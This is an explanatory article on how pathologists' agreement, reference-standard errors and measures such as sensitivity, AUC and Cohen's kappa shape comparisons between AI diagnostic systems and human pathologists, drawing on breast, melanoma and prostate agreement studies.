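# Human baselines for AI diagnostic systems in pathology: how expert agreement and task difficulty set the benchmark

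## What does it mean for an AI to read slides as well as a pathologist?

Pathologists are doctors who diagnose disease from samples of the body. In histopathology, which deals with solid tissue, they examine thin stained slices under a microscope or on a screen and decide what disease, if any, is present. For most cancers, this is how doctors establish whether a patient has the disease and which kind it is, and often how they choose the next treatment. Developers now train AI systems to do parts of this work from scanned slides, and they usually report a system's performance by comparing it with that of pathologists. The pathologists' measured performance in such a comparison is the human baseline.

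Claims that an AI reaches this baseline can rest on different tests, and an AI could pass either of the two described here and fail the other. Xinhua's *AI as good as humans at predicting breast cancer outcomes* (2026) covers two Australian-led studies, with data from more than 5,600 patients, of AI models that count immune cells inside breast tumours. Here "as good as" means that the AI's scores gave similar information to the pathologists' scores about how patients would fare, although the scores were not identical. In *High Throughput Truthing (HTT) of Pathologist Annotations as a Reference Standard*, Elfer, Dudgeon and Gallas (2021) planned a different test for the same cell-counting task at the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices. They planned to test whether the algorithm differs from pathologists by more than pathologists differ from one another.

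### From biopsy to diagnosis

*Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes for computer scientists how tissue is prepared before anyone reads it. A clinician removes the tissue by biopsy, which usually takes a small piece of the suspicious area, or by resection, which takes all of it. Tissue starts to degrade once it loses its blood supply, so laboratory staff fix it in a formaldehyde solution. The pathologist examines a large specimen, such as a whole lung or colon, by eye and picks the parts worth processing. The rest will not appear on any slide.

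Technicians then replace the water in the tissue with paraffin wax, cut the hardened block into slices 2 to 5 thousandths of a millimetre thick, and mount the slices on glass. The slices are almost transparent, so they need staining. The routine stain, haematoxylin and eosin, colours cell nuclei blue-purple and the surrounding protein pink. To check whether cells carry a particular protein, the laboratory also uses a stain called immunohistochemistry, in which antibodies attach to that protein and make it visible, typically in brown.

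For AI, the laboratory also has to scan the glass into a whole-slide image, a high-resolution digital copy of the entire slide. Li (2026), in *Digital Pathology and Artificial Intelligence*, puts the usual file size at 1 to 3 gigabytes, and Dammak and colleagues say that a large sample can exceed 10 gigabytes. Pathologists can also make diagnoses from these images, and the FDA approved the first scanning system for that purpose in 2017.

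A pathologist first examines a slide at low magnification to see the tissue's overall architecture and the borders of any lesion, then at high magnification to see the shape of nuclei and the number of dividing cells. In Live Science's *AI trained to 'think' like human pathologists*, Zhi Huang, a pathology researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, compares this to a rescue helicopter that scans the landscape before it swoops in.

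The slide alone is often not enough for a diagnosis. Dammak and colleagues give the example of two bowel diseases, ulcerative colitis and a colitis that accompanies diverticula (small pouches in the bowel wall), which can look the same on the slide but can be distinguished by the patient's history. A pathologist can read that history, order another stain, or ask for a fresh slice when a fold or an air bubble spoils the first one. An AI system typically has only the image. So a test that gives both the pathologist and the AI a single image measures only part of the pathologist's job, possibly the part that suits the AI best.

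The answers in such a test take several forms. Some are yes or no, such as whether a lymph node contains cancer. Others are grades on an ordered scale. For example, pathologists sort prostate cancers into five grade groups by how far the glands have lost their normal structure. Others are counts or percentages, such as the share of tumour cells that carry PD-L1, a protein doctors use to help choose lung cancer treatment. Recent systems also produce free-text answers.

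Percentage scores are often converted into categories before anyone acts on them. For PD-L1, 1% and 50% are common cutoffs, and according to *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Pathology* the difference between 0% and 1% can decide whether a patient may receive an expensive immunotherapy. This conversion affects how well readers seem to agree. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, three pathologists scored PD-L1 in 199 lung cancers. Their percentages differed by 8% on average, but all three chose the same category in only 62% of cases.

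### The four parts of a comparison

Every comparison of an AI with pathologists has four parts: the cases, the reference standard, the human readers and the measure. The reference standard is the answer researchers treat as correct when they compute scores. Many papers call it "ground truth", though it can be wrong. A reader is anyone who gives an answer for each case, including an AI system when researchers treat it as a reader.

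*DALPHIN* (Lems, Moonemans and colleagues, 2026), a public benchmark for AI systems that answer questions about pathology images, shows all four. The cases are samples from 300 patients in six countries, with 130 diagnoses, some of them rare. The reference standard for each case is the answer of the pathologist who contributed it. The human readers are 31 pathologists, seven of them still in training, whom the researchers grouped by how well they knew the relevant subspecialty. The measure depends on the question. For example, an answer that names a nearby organ gets partial credit, while answers about whether a lesion is a tumour are scored with several kinds of error rate.

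Changing any one part of the comparison can change the result even if the AI stays the same. The reference standard is the easiest part to overlook. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* describes this problem in a plan to validate a prostate AI across several hospitals. Each hospital's own pathologists had supplied the reference grades. If the AI scored worse at one hospital, the cause might be unfamiliar slides or differences in how the local pathologists graded. The researchers' solution was to have one experienced pathologist regrade a sample of slides from every hospital.

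*High Time for Pathology AI* points out that estimates of how often pathologists err depend on the specialty, the mix of cases and what counts as a disagreement. So there is no single pathologist accuracy for an AI to beat, because any figure applies to particular pathologists reading particular slides under a particular definition of error.

### Why pathology is a special case

In other areas of medical imaging, pathology often supplies the reference. For example, researchers can use a biopsy to check an AI that looks for cervical cancer in photographs of the cervix. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Based Cervical Cancer Screening on Images Taken during Visual Inspection* accepted only studies that confirmed at least their positive cases this way. The person reading the biopsy does a different job with different evidence, so they can check the person reading the photograph.

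An AI that reads biopsies usually can't be checked against a more authoritative test, because the pathologist's diagnosis is often final. AHRQ PSNet's *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens* (2015), a summary from a US government patient-safety site, calls microscopic review of tissue the gold standard for diagnosing cancer, and most of medicine treats it that way. Researchers therefore score the AI against a pathologist's judgement, then compare its score with those of other pathologists, who are making the same kind of judgement from the same kind of evidence.

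Suppose that Dr A's diagnoses are the reference standard, and that Dr B and an AI are the readers. Every disagreement between the two doctors then counts as B's error. If they swapped roles, the same disagreements would count as A's errors, although the tissue would be unchanged. In some of these cases one doctor has plainly missed something, but others may have no correct answer. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) observe in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* that breast tissue runs continuously from benign to malignant and that the diagnostic boundaries are imposed on it.

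*Seeing the random forest through the decision trees* notes that pathologists' opinions are used both to train diagnostic AI systems and to test them. If the same few pathologists label the training slides and write the reference for the test, an AI can learn their habits, including the debatable ones, and be marked correct for following them. A pathologist from another hospital with different but equally defensible habits would be marked wrong on the same cases.

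*Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* (Zabihollahy, Mankaruos and colleagues, 2025) separates "gold standard", the most accurate information obtainable, which may require long follow-up and molecular tests, from "ground truth", the expert opinion used in its place. An FDA poster more bluntly lists its reference standard as "Noisy truth by pathologists".

Genetic tests or patients' later health can sometimes settle a pathology question, but for much of pathologists' everyday work, other pathologists are the only available judges. This is why agreement between readers matters as much as accuracy. AI for eye images often has to rely on specialists' opinions too, because doctors rarely take tissue from a suspected melanoma inside the eye.

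### Measures of accuracy

For a yes-or-no question, comparing a reader's answers with the reference standard sorts the cases into four groups: true positives (TP, diseased cases that the reader called diseased), false negatives (FN, diseased cases that the reader missed), true negatives (TN, healthy cases that the reader called healthy) and false positives (FP, false alarms). The usual measures follow directly, as in *Validation of digital microscopy*:

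sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Accuracy depends heavily on how common the disease is in the test set, even though sensitivity and specificity do not, at least as long as the cancers are equally hard to spot. A reader who sees 200 slides, 100 of them with cancer, and finds 90 of the cancers while raising 20 false alarms has a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 80% and an accuracy of 85%. If only 20 of the 200 slides showed cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean 18 cancers found and 36 false alarms. Accuracy would drop to 81%, which is lower than the 90% that someone would score by calling every slide in that set healthy.

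A pathologist or an AI can raise sensitivity by accepting lower specificity, or the reverse, so neither means much alone. In DALPHIN, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found tumours with a sensitivity on a par with the subspecialty experts', but its specificity was 35.7% lower than that of the pathologists in training because it called too many things tumours. OpenAI's GPT-5 made the opposite error and missed too many tumours.

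Most AI systems that answer yes-or-no questions produce a score for each slide, say from 0 to 1, and call the slide positive above some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve. The area under it, the AUC, sums up the curve in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased slide gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one:

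AUC = (pairs in which the diseased slide scores higher + half the ties) / (diseased slides × healthy slides)

If two cancer slides score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy slides score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the cancer slide scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one cancer slide and one healthy slide, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

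Pathologists normally call a slide cancer or no cancer without giving a score, so each pathologist has a single point on the ROC plot instead of a curve. An AI's AUC therefore has no direct human counterpart unless researchers ask the pathologists to rate their confidence. Researchers can still check whether the AI's curve passes above a pathologist's point, which means that at some threshold the AI is more sensitive at the same specificity. For the comparison to be fair, the developers must fix that threshold before they see the test results.

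### Measures of agreement

When it isn't clear which reader is right, researchers can measure percentage agreement, the percentage of cases on which two readers give the same answer. But some of this agreement can be due to chance, since two people who decide by flipping coins will agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts that free part. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement to expect by chance, then

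kappa = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₑ is the sum, across all categories, of the share of cases one reader puts in a category multiplied by the share the other reader puts in it. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when readers agree less often than expected by chance.

A consequence of kappa's chance term confuses many readers of the literature. The table shows kappa for two sets of 100 slides, with two pathologists agreeing on 90 slides in each set.

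| | Each reader calls half the slides positive | Each reader calls 10% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Both say positive | 45 | 5 |
| Both say negative | 45 | 85 |
| They differ | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement (Pₒ) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement (Pₑ) | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 |

When both readers call nearly every slide negative, they would agree on most slides by chance, so 90% agreement counts for much less. On a widely used scale, the first result would be "substantial" agreement and the second "moderate".

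The same thing happens with real readings. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) compared two examiners' verdicts on the left eyes of 60 dogs. The examiners agreed on 88% of the eyes, but almost every verdict was "fit for breeding", and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the two verdicts were about equally common, with agreement still at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77.

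Statisticians often call this a paradox, but the low figure is informative. In the right-hand column of the table, 15 slides were called positive by at least one reader, and the readers agreed on only 5 of those. If the positives are the cancers, that is poor agreement, and the 90% figure hides it. Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting agreement separately for positive and negative calls, which makes the problem visible.

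The trouble starts when people read kappa as a grade for the readers' skill. Imagine two pathologists who each have a sensitivity and specificity of 95% and whose mistakes are unrelated. On slides of which half show disease, their kappa will be about 0.81. With 10% diseased it will be about 0.61, and with 2%, as in a screening programme, about 0.25. They are the same two people, reading equally well each time. (Real pathologists tend to stumble on the same difficult slides, so the exact figures would differ, but the direction would not.)

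### Kappa for grades

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike. On a five-step grading scale that seems harsh, because confusing grade 1 with grade 2 matters less than confusing it with grade 5. Quadratic weighted kappa, which studies of AI for prostate grading often report, penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance. In the form that *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) gives, with k grades,

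w(i, j) = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − (sum of w × observed counts) / (sum of w × counts expected by chance)

The sums run over every pair of grades the two readers might give. With five grades, a one-step disagreement is penalized only 1/16 as much as a four-step disagreement.

Suppose two readers use all five grades equally often, agree exactly on 60% of slides, and differ by one grade on the other 40%. Their ordinary kappa is 0.50, but their quadratic weighted kappa is 0.90. Both figures are correct, and a press release could use either. The gap is smaller in one set of real data. *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* (Li, Gao and Yu, 2023) reanalysed one radiologist's 31 assessments of liver tumours and reported 0.57 with ordinary kappa, 0.67 when the penalty grew in proportion to the distance between ratings,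 and 0.75 with quadratic weighted kappa.

Weighted kappa also depends on the case mix, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) confirms. If the same two readers see only slides that they place in grade 1 or grade 2, half in each, their quadratic weighted kappa falls from 0.90 to 0.20, even though they still agree exactly on 60% of slides and miss by one grade on the rest. A test set that runs from the mildest to the most aggressive tumours makes every reader, human or AI, look better, because kappa compares their misses with those expected by chance, which are often large across such a wide range.

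### Comparing kappas between studies

Kappas from different studies are hard to compare unless the sets of slides have similar proportions of each diagnosis, but developers often compare them anyway. For example, an AI might reach a kappa of 0.75 against the reference standard on a balanced test set, and its developers might compare this with an older paper in which pathologists agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.60 on routine cases. The difference in slides could account for the entire gap. For a fair comparison, the AI and the pathologists need to read the same cases, with the same categories and the same reference, and the paper should report which kappa it used.

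Kappa can mislead even on identical cases, because it also depends on how often each reader uses each category. In *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, an example from outside pathology, three AI models agreed with an expert consensus on 51%, 51% and 52% of items, but their weighted kappas were 0.19, 0.15 and 0.08, respectively.

Kappa is still worth reporting, because percentage agreement has the opposite fault of overstating how well readers agree when one answer dominates. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measures for medical AI, recommends reporting the percentage and a confidence interval (the range of values that the data can plausibly support) alongside kappa. A full table of each reader's answers is better still, because anyone can then recompute whichever measure they trust. *Clinical Value of RNA Sequencing–Based Classifiers*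 gives both percentage agreement and kappa for pathologists reading 405 breast tumours. They agreed 97.3% of the time on whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors (kappa 0.92) and 74.8% of the time on its grade (kappa 0.58). An AI with a kappa of 0.7 would be well short of these pathologists on the receptor question and apparently ahead of them on grading.

We therefore start with how often pathologists agree, and on which diagnoses. We then turn to the harder questions of how errors in the reference diagnoses affect the scores of both AI systems and pathologists, whether a panel of experts or a laboratory test can correct those errors, which slides and pathologists make the comparison fair, and how close an AI system's result must be to the pathologists' to count as a match.

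## How often do pathologists agree, and where do they disagree?

One of the largest studies of agreement between pathologists used breast biopsies, of which American women have about 1.6 million a year. Elmore and colleagues asked 115 practising pathologists in eight US states to diagnose slides that three leading breast specialists had already diagnosed, and compared the answers.

They sorted every diagnosis into four categories, ordered by severity. The mildest is benign tissue without atypia. The second is atypia (atypical hyperplasia), an overgrowth of abnormal-looking cells that is not cancer but raises a woman's risk of getting it. The third is ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which cancer cells fill the milk ducts but have not broken through the duct walls. The fourth is invasive carcinoma, in which cancer cells have broken through those walls.

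The researchers drew 240 biopsies at random from 19,498 cases in New Hampshire and Vermont. They included far more atypia and DCIS than pathologists normally see, to get precise figures for those two diagnoses. Each pathologist read a set of 60 cases, and 27 to 30 pathologists read each slide. For each case they received one routinely stained slide, the woman's age and the type of biopsy. They had no time limit. The researchers supplied no definitions and asked them to diagnose as they would at work.

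The three specialists on the panel first read all 240 slides alone. They all chose the same category for 180 slides (75%) and settled the other 60 by discussion over several day-long meetings. The resulting diagnoses became the reference standard. The specialists' first readings matched this standard 90.3% of the time overall, but only 80% of the time for atypia.

The participants matched the reference diagnosis in 5,194 of 6,900 readings, or 75.3%. This is close to the panel's 75% only by coincidence. For the panel's 75%, three people had to give the same answer, whereas each participant only had to match an answer that was already fixed, which is much easier. On that easier test the panel scored 90.3%, although this slightly overstates their accuracy, since they wrote the reference.

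The table shows how the participants' readings were distributed for each of the panel's diagnoses.

| Panel's diagnosis | Readings | Benign | Atypia | DCIS | Invasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 2,070 | **87%** | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Atypia | 2,070 | 35% | **48%** | 17% | 0.4% |
| DCIS | 2,097 | 6% | 7% | **84%** | 3% |
| Invasive carcinoma | 663 | 0.5% | 0% | 3% | **96%** |

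No category in the table had an agreement rate close to the overall 75.3%. Pathologists almost always recognised invasive cancer but matched the panel on atypia less than half the time. Atypia made up 30% of the readings but 63% of the disagreements. Most disagreements were small, with 88% between neighbouring categories.

Relative to the panel, the participants underdiagnosed more often (15% of readings) than they overdiagnosed (10%). For atypia, they chose a milder category twice as often as a more serious one. Diagnosing atypia as DCIS can lead to surgery, radiation or hormone treatment that the woman doesn't need, while diagnosing it as benign can mean she misses the extra monitoring that her risk calls for.

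For example, of the 27 pathologists who read one of the atypia slides, 9 called it benign, 13 atypia and 5 DCIS. An AI that answered "atypia" would agree with the reference standard, as slightly under half of the pathologists did.

Disagreement was spread across most of the participating pathologists and most of the cases. The researchers also checked whether the panel's answers were the cause. In 17 cases, the panel members had first disagreed and then settled on an answer that differed from the participants' most common one. Replacing the panel's answer with the participants' most common answer in those cases, or dropping the cases, barely changed the results.

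### The same pathologist, months later

The group then ran a similar study on moles and melanomas, *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017). Elmore had the idea after three pathologists read her skin biopsy in three different ways, from benign to invasive melanoma. In the study, 187 pathologists each read 48 slides from a pool of 240, which produced 8,976 readings. A panel of three skin pathology specialists again supplied the reference diagnoses.

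Agreement was hard to measure at first because pathologists used so many different terms for the same slide. The answer form offered 56 diagnostic terms, and the average slide received ten of them. One slide received 18 different terms from 36 pathologists. Many of those terms lead to the same treatment, so the researchers grouped them into five classes according to what a doctor would do next. Class I needs no further treatment. Class II calls for cutting out a margin of skin, and class III calls for a wider one. Classes IV and V are invasive melanomas, which need a margin of at least a centimetre and, in class V, possibly a lymph node biopsy and drugs.

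At least eight months after the first round, 118 of the pathologists read the same glass slides again in a new order, without being told that they had seen them before. The study therefore measured three kinds of agreement.

| Class | Example | Pathologist matches panel | Two pathologists match | Pathologist matches own earlier reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | 92% | 71% | 77% |
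| II | Moderately abnormal mole | 25% | 25% | 35% |
| III | Severely abnormal mole, or melanoma still within the top layer of skin | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | 43% | 46% | 63% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | 72% | 77% | 83% |
| All | | 52% | 55% | 67% |

The first column of percentages groups slides by the panel's class, and the other two group them by the class a pathologist chose in the first round. This is why agreement for class I is 92% in one column and 71% in the next. When the panel judged a slide harmless (class I), nearly all participants agreed. But participants put 29% of their readings in class I, while the panel put only 10% of the slides there, so many of their class I readings were of slides that the panel and some colleagues put in a higher class.

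The test set had a much higher proportion of difficult lesions than a clinic sees. After reweighting the results to match everyday practice, the researchers estimated that a panel would confirm about 83% of diagnoses. Results in the middle classes were poor, though. Participants put 15% of the lesions that the panel diagnosed as thin invasive melanoma in class I or II, which lead to little or no further surgery.

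The last column is the most useful for setting a human benchmark. Pathologists who read the same slide twice put it in a different class a third of the time (kappa 0.57), while two different pathologists disagreed on a slide's class 45% of the time (kappa 0.42). This suggests that most disagreement between pathologists reflects inconsistency within individual readers, and only about 12 percentage points reflect lasting differences between them, such as training or temperament. The estimate is rough because the two comparisons cover slightly different sets of readers.

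Some of the reversals were large. When pathologists reread slides they had first classified as invasive melanoma, they changed 87 of 1,871 readings to class I or II.

Breast biopsies show a similar pattern. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier work in which pathologists reread biopsies they had diagnosed six months before. They reached the same diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer, 84% for DCIS and 53% for atypia. Pathologists also disagree with one another more often on the diagnoses they repeat less consistently.

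### Do specialists agree better?

Most of the participants in these two studies were general pathologists, and experts might disagree less. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, tested eight experts with a median of 34 years' experience. They read scans of 792 skin lesions that eight German hospitals had removed on suspicion of melanoma. The hospitals enrolled the lesions consecutively rather than selecting them for difficulty. The experts also saw the patient's age, sex, skin type and history of melanoma, and the location of the lesion.

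All eight experts chose the same category out of four (invasive melanoma, melanoma in situ, mole, or something else) in 53.5% of cases, and at least five agreed in 90.9%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two readers, was 0.70 overall. For melanoma in situ, which has not yet grown below the top layer of skin, it was 0.43, moderate agreement at best. The experts agreed unanimously on 10 of 73 such lesions.

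The panel failed to reach a majority on 34 of the 103 invasive melanomas that were at most a millimetre thick, but on only 3 of the 96 thicker ones.

Disagreement is milder over perineural invasion, in which prostate cancer grows along or around a nerve. It tends to go with a worse outcome, and pathologists only have to decide whether it is present. Egevad, Delahunt and colleagues (2021), in *Interobserver reproducibility of perineural invasion of prostatic adenocarcinoma in needle biopsies*, had four specialists look for it in 212 biopsy cores, half of which had originally been reported as positive. Average kappa for the four ranged from 0.67 to 0.75, and they disagreed on 52 cores, about a quarter. One of the four had reported the same biopsies five to seven years earlier and now gave the same answer for 93% of them.

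Egevad and colleagues regard this as relatively good agreement, and it is better than agreement on prostate cancer grading. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* gives typical kappas for grading of 0.4 to 0.5 between general pathologists and 0.6 to 0.7 between specialists, so even specialists often disagree.

### Why pathologists disagree

Pathologists disagree partly because the disease varies continuously, while the diagnostic categories divide it at chosen points. Suppose abnormality could be scored from 0 to 100, with the official line between atypia and DCIS at 50. Five pathologists try to apply that line but draw it at 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60. All five give a lesion at 90 the same diagnosis, but two call a lesion at 48 DCIS and three call it atypia. If the official line moved to 60 and the pathologists' lines shifted with it, all five would call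 the lesion at 48 atypia, but they would disagree about lesions near 60.

This also helps to explain why agreement is so low in the middle categories. Atypia has two borders, while benign tissue and invasive cancer each have one, so a larger share of atypia cases lie close to a border. The same is true of classes II to IV in the skin study. Expertise can't remove the borderline cases, because even a perfectly trained reader would have to put them on one side or the other.

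Experts also differ in where they draw the line between diagnoses. Among the eight melanoma experts, who all reviewed the same 792 slides, the share called melanoma in situ ranged from 4.7% to 18.6%. The most experienced of them used that diagnosis least and invasive melanoma most. Kenneth Bloom, a pathologist and diagnostics executive interviewed for a trade magazine (Titus, 2015), says pathologists learn such habits from whoever trained them. Colleagues who regularly compare diagnoses can come to agree, but they may settle on a line that another good department would reject, so agreement within a single hospital is weak evidence that its diagnoses are right.

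Some disagreements are more straightforward because they come from oversights. In the prostate study, the researchers re-examined the disputed cores with an antibody stain that marks nerves. They could still find the disputed structure in 35 cores, and in 8 of those at least one specialist had missed an obvious nerve. The fastest reader, at a median of 39 seconds per core, reported perineural invasion in 79 cores, while the other three took 79 to 116 seconds and reported it in 103 to 114. Speed may not fully explain the difference, because the fastest reader was also never wrong when reporting invasion, which suggests caution. On the breast panel, two of the three specialists at first overlooked a tiny spot of invasive cancer in a slide that was mostly DCIS, and the panel confirmed it when they met. Experience probably helps prevent oversights, but more time or a second reader also helps,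 and an AI that searches every part of the slide might too.

The nerve stain exposed another common problem, which is telling similar structures apart. In 18 of the 35 cores, the confusion was with bundles of muscle or connective tissue that resemble nerves. The routine stain didn't show the right answer clearly enough, but the nerve stain usually did, and it confirmed invasion in 31 of the 35 cores. One of the four original readers interpreted the nerve stains, so the check was not fully independent. Training helps a pathologist recognise a nerve, but these readers were already specialists and needed more information than the routine stain gave them.

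A stain doesn't help when the definition is vague. In seven of the disputed cores, at least one specialist was unsure whether the cancer was close enough to the nerve to count as perineural invasion. A 1985 definition covers invasion "in, around, and through the nerves". Others include cancer outside the nerve if it surrounds at least a third of the circumference. Bahmad, Mirzabeigi and colleagues (2026), in *Perineural invasion in solid tumors*, note that these varying thresholds make studies hard to compare and limit the training of AI models. Individual pathologists can't fix this with more experience because the profession has to agree on a rule, and that rule may still not be the one that best predicts how patients do.

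Finally, the slide may not contain enough tissue, or the routine stain may not reveal the invasion. When the prostate researchers cut fresh slices for the nerve stain, the structure in question was missing from 14 of the 49 cores they could re-cut. Bahmad and colleagues list crushed nerves, small nerves and awkward cutting angles among the reasons pathologists miss perineural invasion. They also cite a stomach cancer study in which staining both the nerves and the cancer cells revealed invasion in 65% of cases, compared with 38% with the routine stain alone.

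Most of these causes appear in the breast panel's disagreements. Allison, Reisch and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding diagnostic variability in breast pathology*, analysed transcripts of 16 hours of the panel's meetings, covering 201 cases. The specialists mostly differed over whether a lesion met the criteria for a diagnosis, especially atypia. Other disagreements involved poor slides or too little material. Some arose only because somebody had put a written diagnosis into the wrong category, and the team designed a standard form to prevent this. Any study that converts free-text reports into categories, including one that scores a chatbot's answers, can create disagreements in the same way.

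### How much does expertise help?

In the breast study, pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched the panel 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. The rate was 81% for pathologists with a primary academic post and 74% for those with no academic affiliation. It was 79% for those with specialist training or a reputation for breast expertise and 74% for the rest, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. *Pathologist characteristics associated with accuracy and reproducibility of melanocytic skin lesion interpretation* (2018) also links specialty training and experience to higher accuracy.

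These gains are real but modest compared with the gap in accuracy between atypia and invasive cancer. They are also hard to interpret, because "accuracy" in these studies means agreement with a panel of specialists, and a specialist may match the panel partly because they share training and a sense of where to draw the lines between diagnoses. The breast researchers point out that there is no evidence that the panel's classifications predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do.

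### The objection that nobody works from one slide

Many pathologists reacted badly to the breast study, especially after newspapers reported it as a story about wrong diagnoses. Halasey collected some of their complaints in *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration*. David Dabbs, chief of pathology at a women's hospital in Pittsburgh, said that no study of real practice could start with "Here's one slide, tell me what you think." At work, pathologists have several slides and some information about the patient, and they can order more stains or show a difficult case to a colleague. Eric Walk of Roche Diagnostics added that the researchers had stacked the test with hard cases.

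Dabbs also argued that some apparent errors are deliberate. A needle biopsy samples only part of a lesion. If a pathologist calls a borderline sample atypia instead of low-grade DCIS, the surgeon will remove the whole area anyway, and the pathologist can make the more serious diagnosis later with better evidence. Bloom made a similar point to Titus, that the choice between two labels matters little if both lead to the same operation.

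The second argument explains few of the disagreements. The habit Dabbs describes would lead pathologists to call the panel's DCIS atypia, which happened in only 146 of the 1,706 disagreements. It can't explain the 719 readings in which pathologists called the panel's atypia benign.

The complaint about the single slide is stronger, and Elmore and colleagues accept much of it. They used one slide per case to persuade busy people to take part, and they concede that they don't know how the surplus of hard cases affected performance. They also say it isn't feasible to add so many test cases to a pathologist's daily work unnoticed. In the skin study, they add that many skin biopsies have only one slide, and that the diagnosis often depends on one area of it.

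The design of the breast study weakens the objection. The panel read the same single slides as the participants, so neither had extra tissue. For each case, the panel had also chosen the slide that best represented its diagnosis, which should have made agreement easier.

Participants worked without second opinions, but they could say when they wanted one, and they did so for 36% of readings. They matched the panel on 63% of those readings and 82% of the others. Nearly half of all disagreements still came from readings for which the pathologist had not wanted a second opinion, because there were many more of them.

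Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues later used the breast data to simulate different rules for when a second pathologist should review a case, in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions* (2016). According to a commentary by Cutler and Kolter, the share of readings that differed from the panel fell from 24.7% to 18% when every case got a second opinion, and the second opinion helped whether or not the first pathologist had been confident. The critics were therefore right that the one-slide, one-reader figure understates what a well-run department can do, but the simulation also implies that about three-quarters of the disagreement would remain.

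Disagreement also appears to depend on hospital practice. The German melanoma panel disagreed with the hospitals' original diagnoses in 14.9% of cases overall. The rate was 5.7% at one hospital and 17.5% to 19.3% at the other five with enough cases to report separately. The hospital with the lowest rate requires two pathologists for every melanoma diagnosis and routinely orders extra stains for suspicious lesions. It also often images ambiguous lesions before surgery, so its lower rate can't be attributed to the second reader alone.

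Pathologists sometimes still disagree after reviewing a slide together. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* describes ten breast biopsies that local pathologists had reviewed as a group without reaching a consensus on atypia. The biopsies then went to 13 national experts.

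## What do errors in the reference do to the scores?

When pathologists read the same mole or melanoma twice, they put it in a different class a third of the time, so a reference standard made of single readings will contain mistakes. An AI's score falls when it disagrees with those mistakes and rises when it repeats them.

### A perfect AI and an imperfect pathologist

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 slides, 200 show cancer (a prevalence of 20%). The reference is the diagnoses of one pathologist, who has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The pathologist therefore finds 180 of the cancers, misses 20, and wrongly diagnoses cancer on 40 of the 800 slides without it. An AI then reads the same slides and diagnoses all of them correctly.

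The reference lists 220 slides as cancer, of which 180 are real cancers and 40 are false alarms. The AI labels only the 180 real cancers as cancer, so its measured sensitivity is 180/220, or 82%. The reference lists 780 slides as healthy, and the AI agrees on 760 of them, for a measured specificity of 97%. The pathologist made all 60 of the errors counted against the AI.

A more general formula has to allow for the AI's own errors. Let Se and Sp be the AI's true sensitivity and specificity. Let PPV be the share of the reference's cancers that really are cancer (180/220 above), and NPV the share of its healthy slides that really are healthy (760/780). Assume that the two readers err independently, so that the AI is no more likely to miss a cancer if the pathologist missed it too, and likewise for false alarms. Then

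measured sensitivity = PPV × Se + (1 − PPV) × (1 − Sp)

measured specificity = NPV × Sp + (1 − NPV) × (1 − Se)

The last term in each line is undeserved credit. In the first line, it comes from healthy slides that the pathologist and the AI both called diseased.

PPV and NPV depend on how common the disease is, so the same flawless AI and the same pathologist score very differently on different test sets.

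| Slides with cancer | Perfect AI's measured sensitivity | Perfect AI's measured specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 82% | 97% |
| 50% | 95% | 90% |

In the first row, 1,000 slides would include 20 cancers. The pathologist would find 18 of them and raise 49 false alarms, and the AI would lose a point for each false alarm it did not repeat.

A second pathologist marked against the same reference would also score below their true accuracy. At 20% prevalence, a colleague with the same skill as the first and independent errors would score 75% for sensitivity and 93% for specificity. The AI still scores higher, although its true lead of 10 points in sensitivity shrinks to about 7. As long as errors are independent and the reference is better than guesswork, the reader with the higher sum of sensitivity and specificity also gets the higher measured sum. Comparing the AI's 82%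 sensitivity with a target fixed in advance, such as 90%, would be a mistake, because no system could reach that target without sharing the reference's errors.

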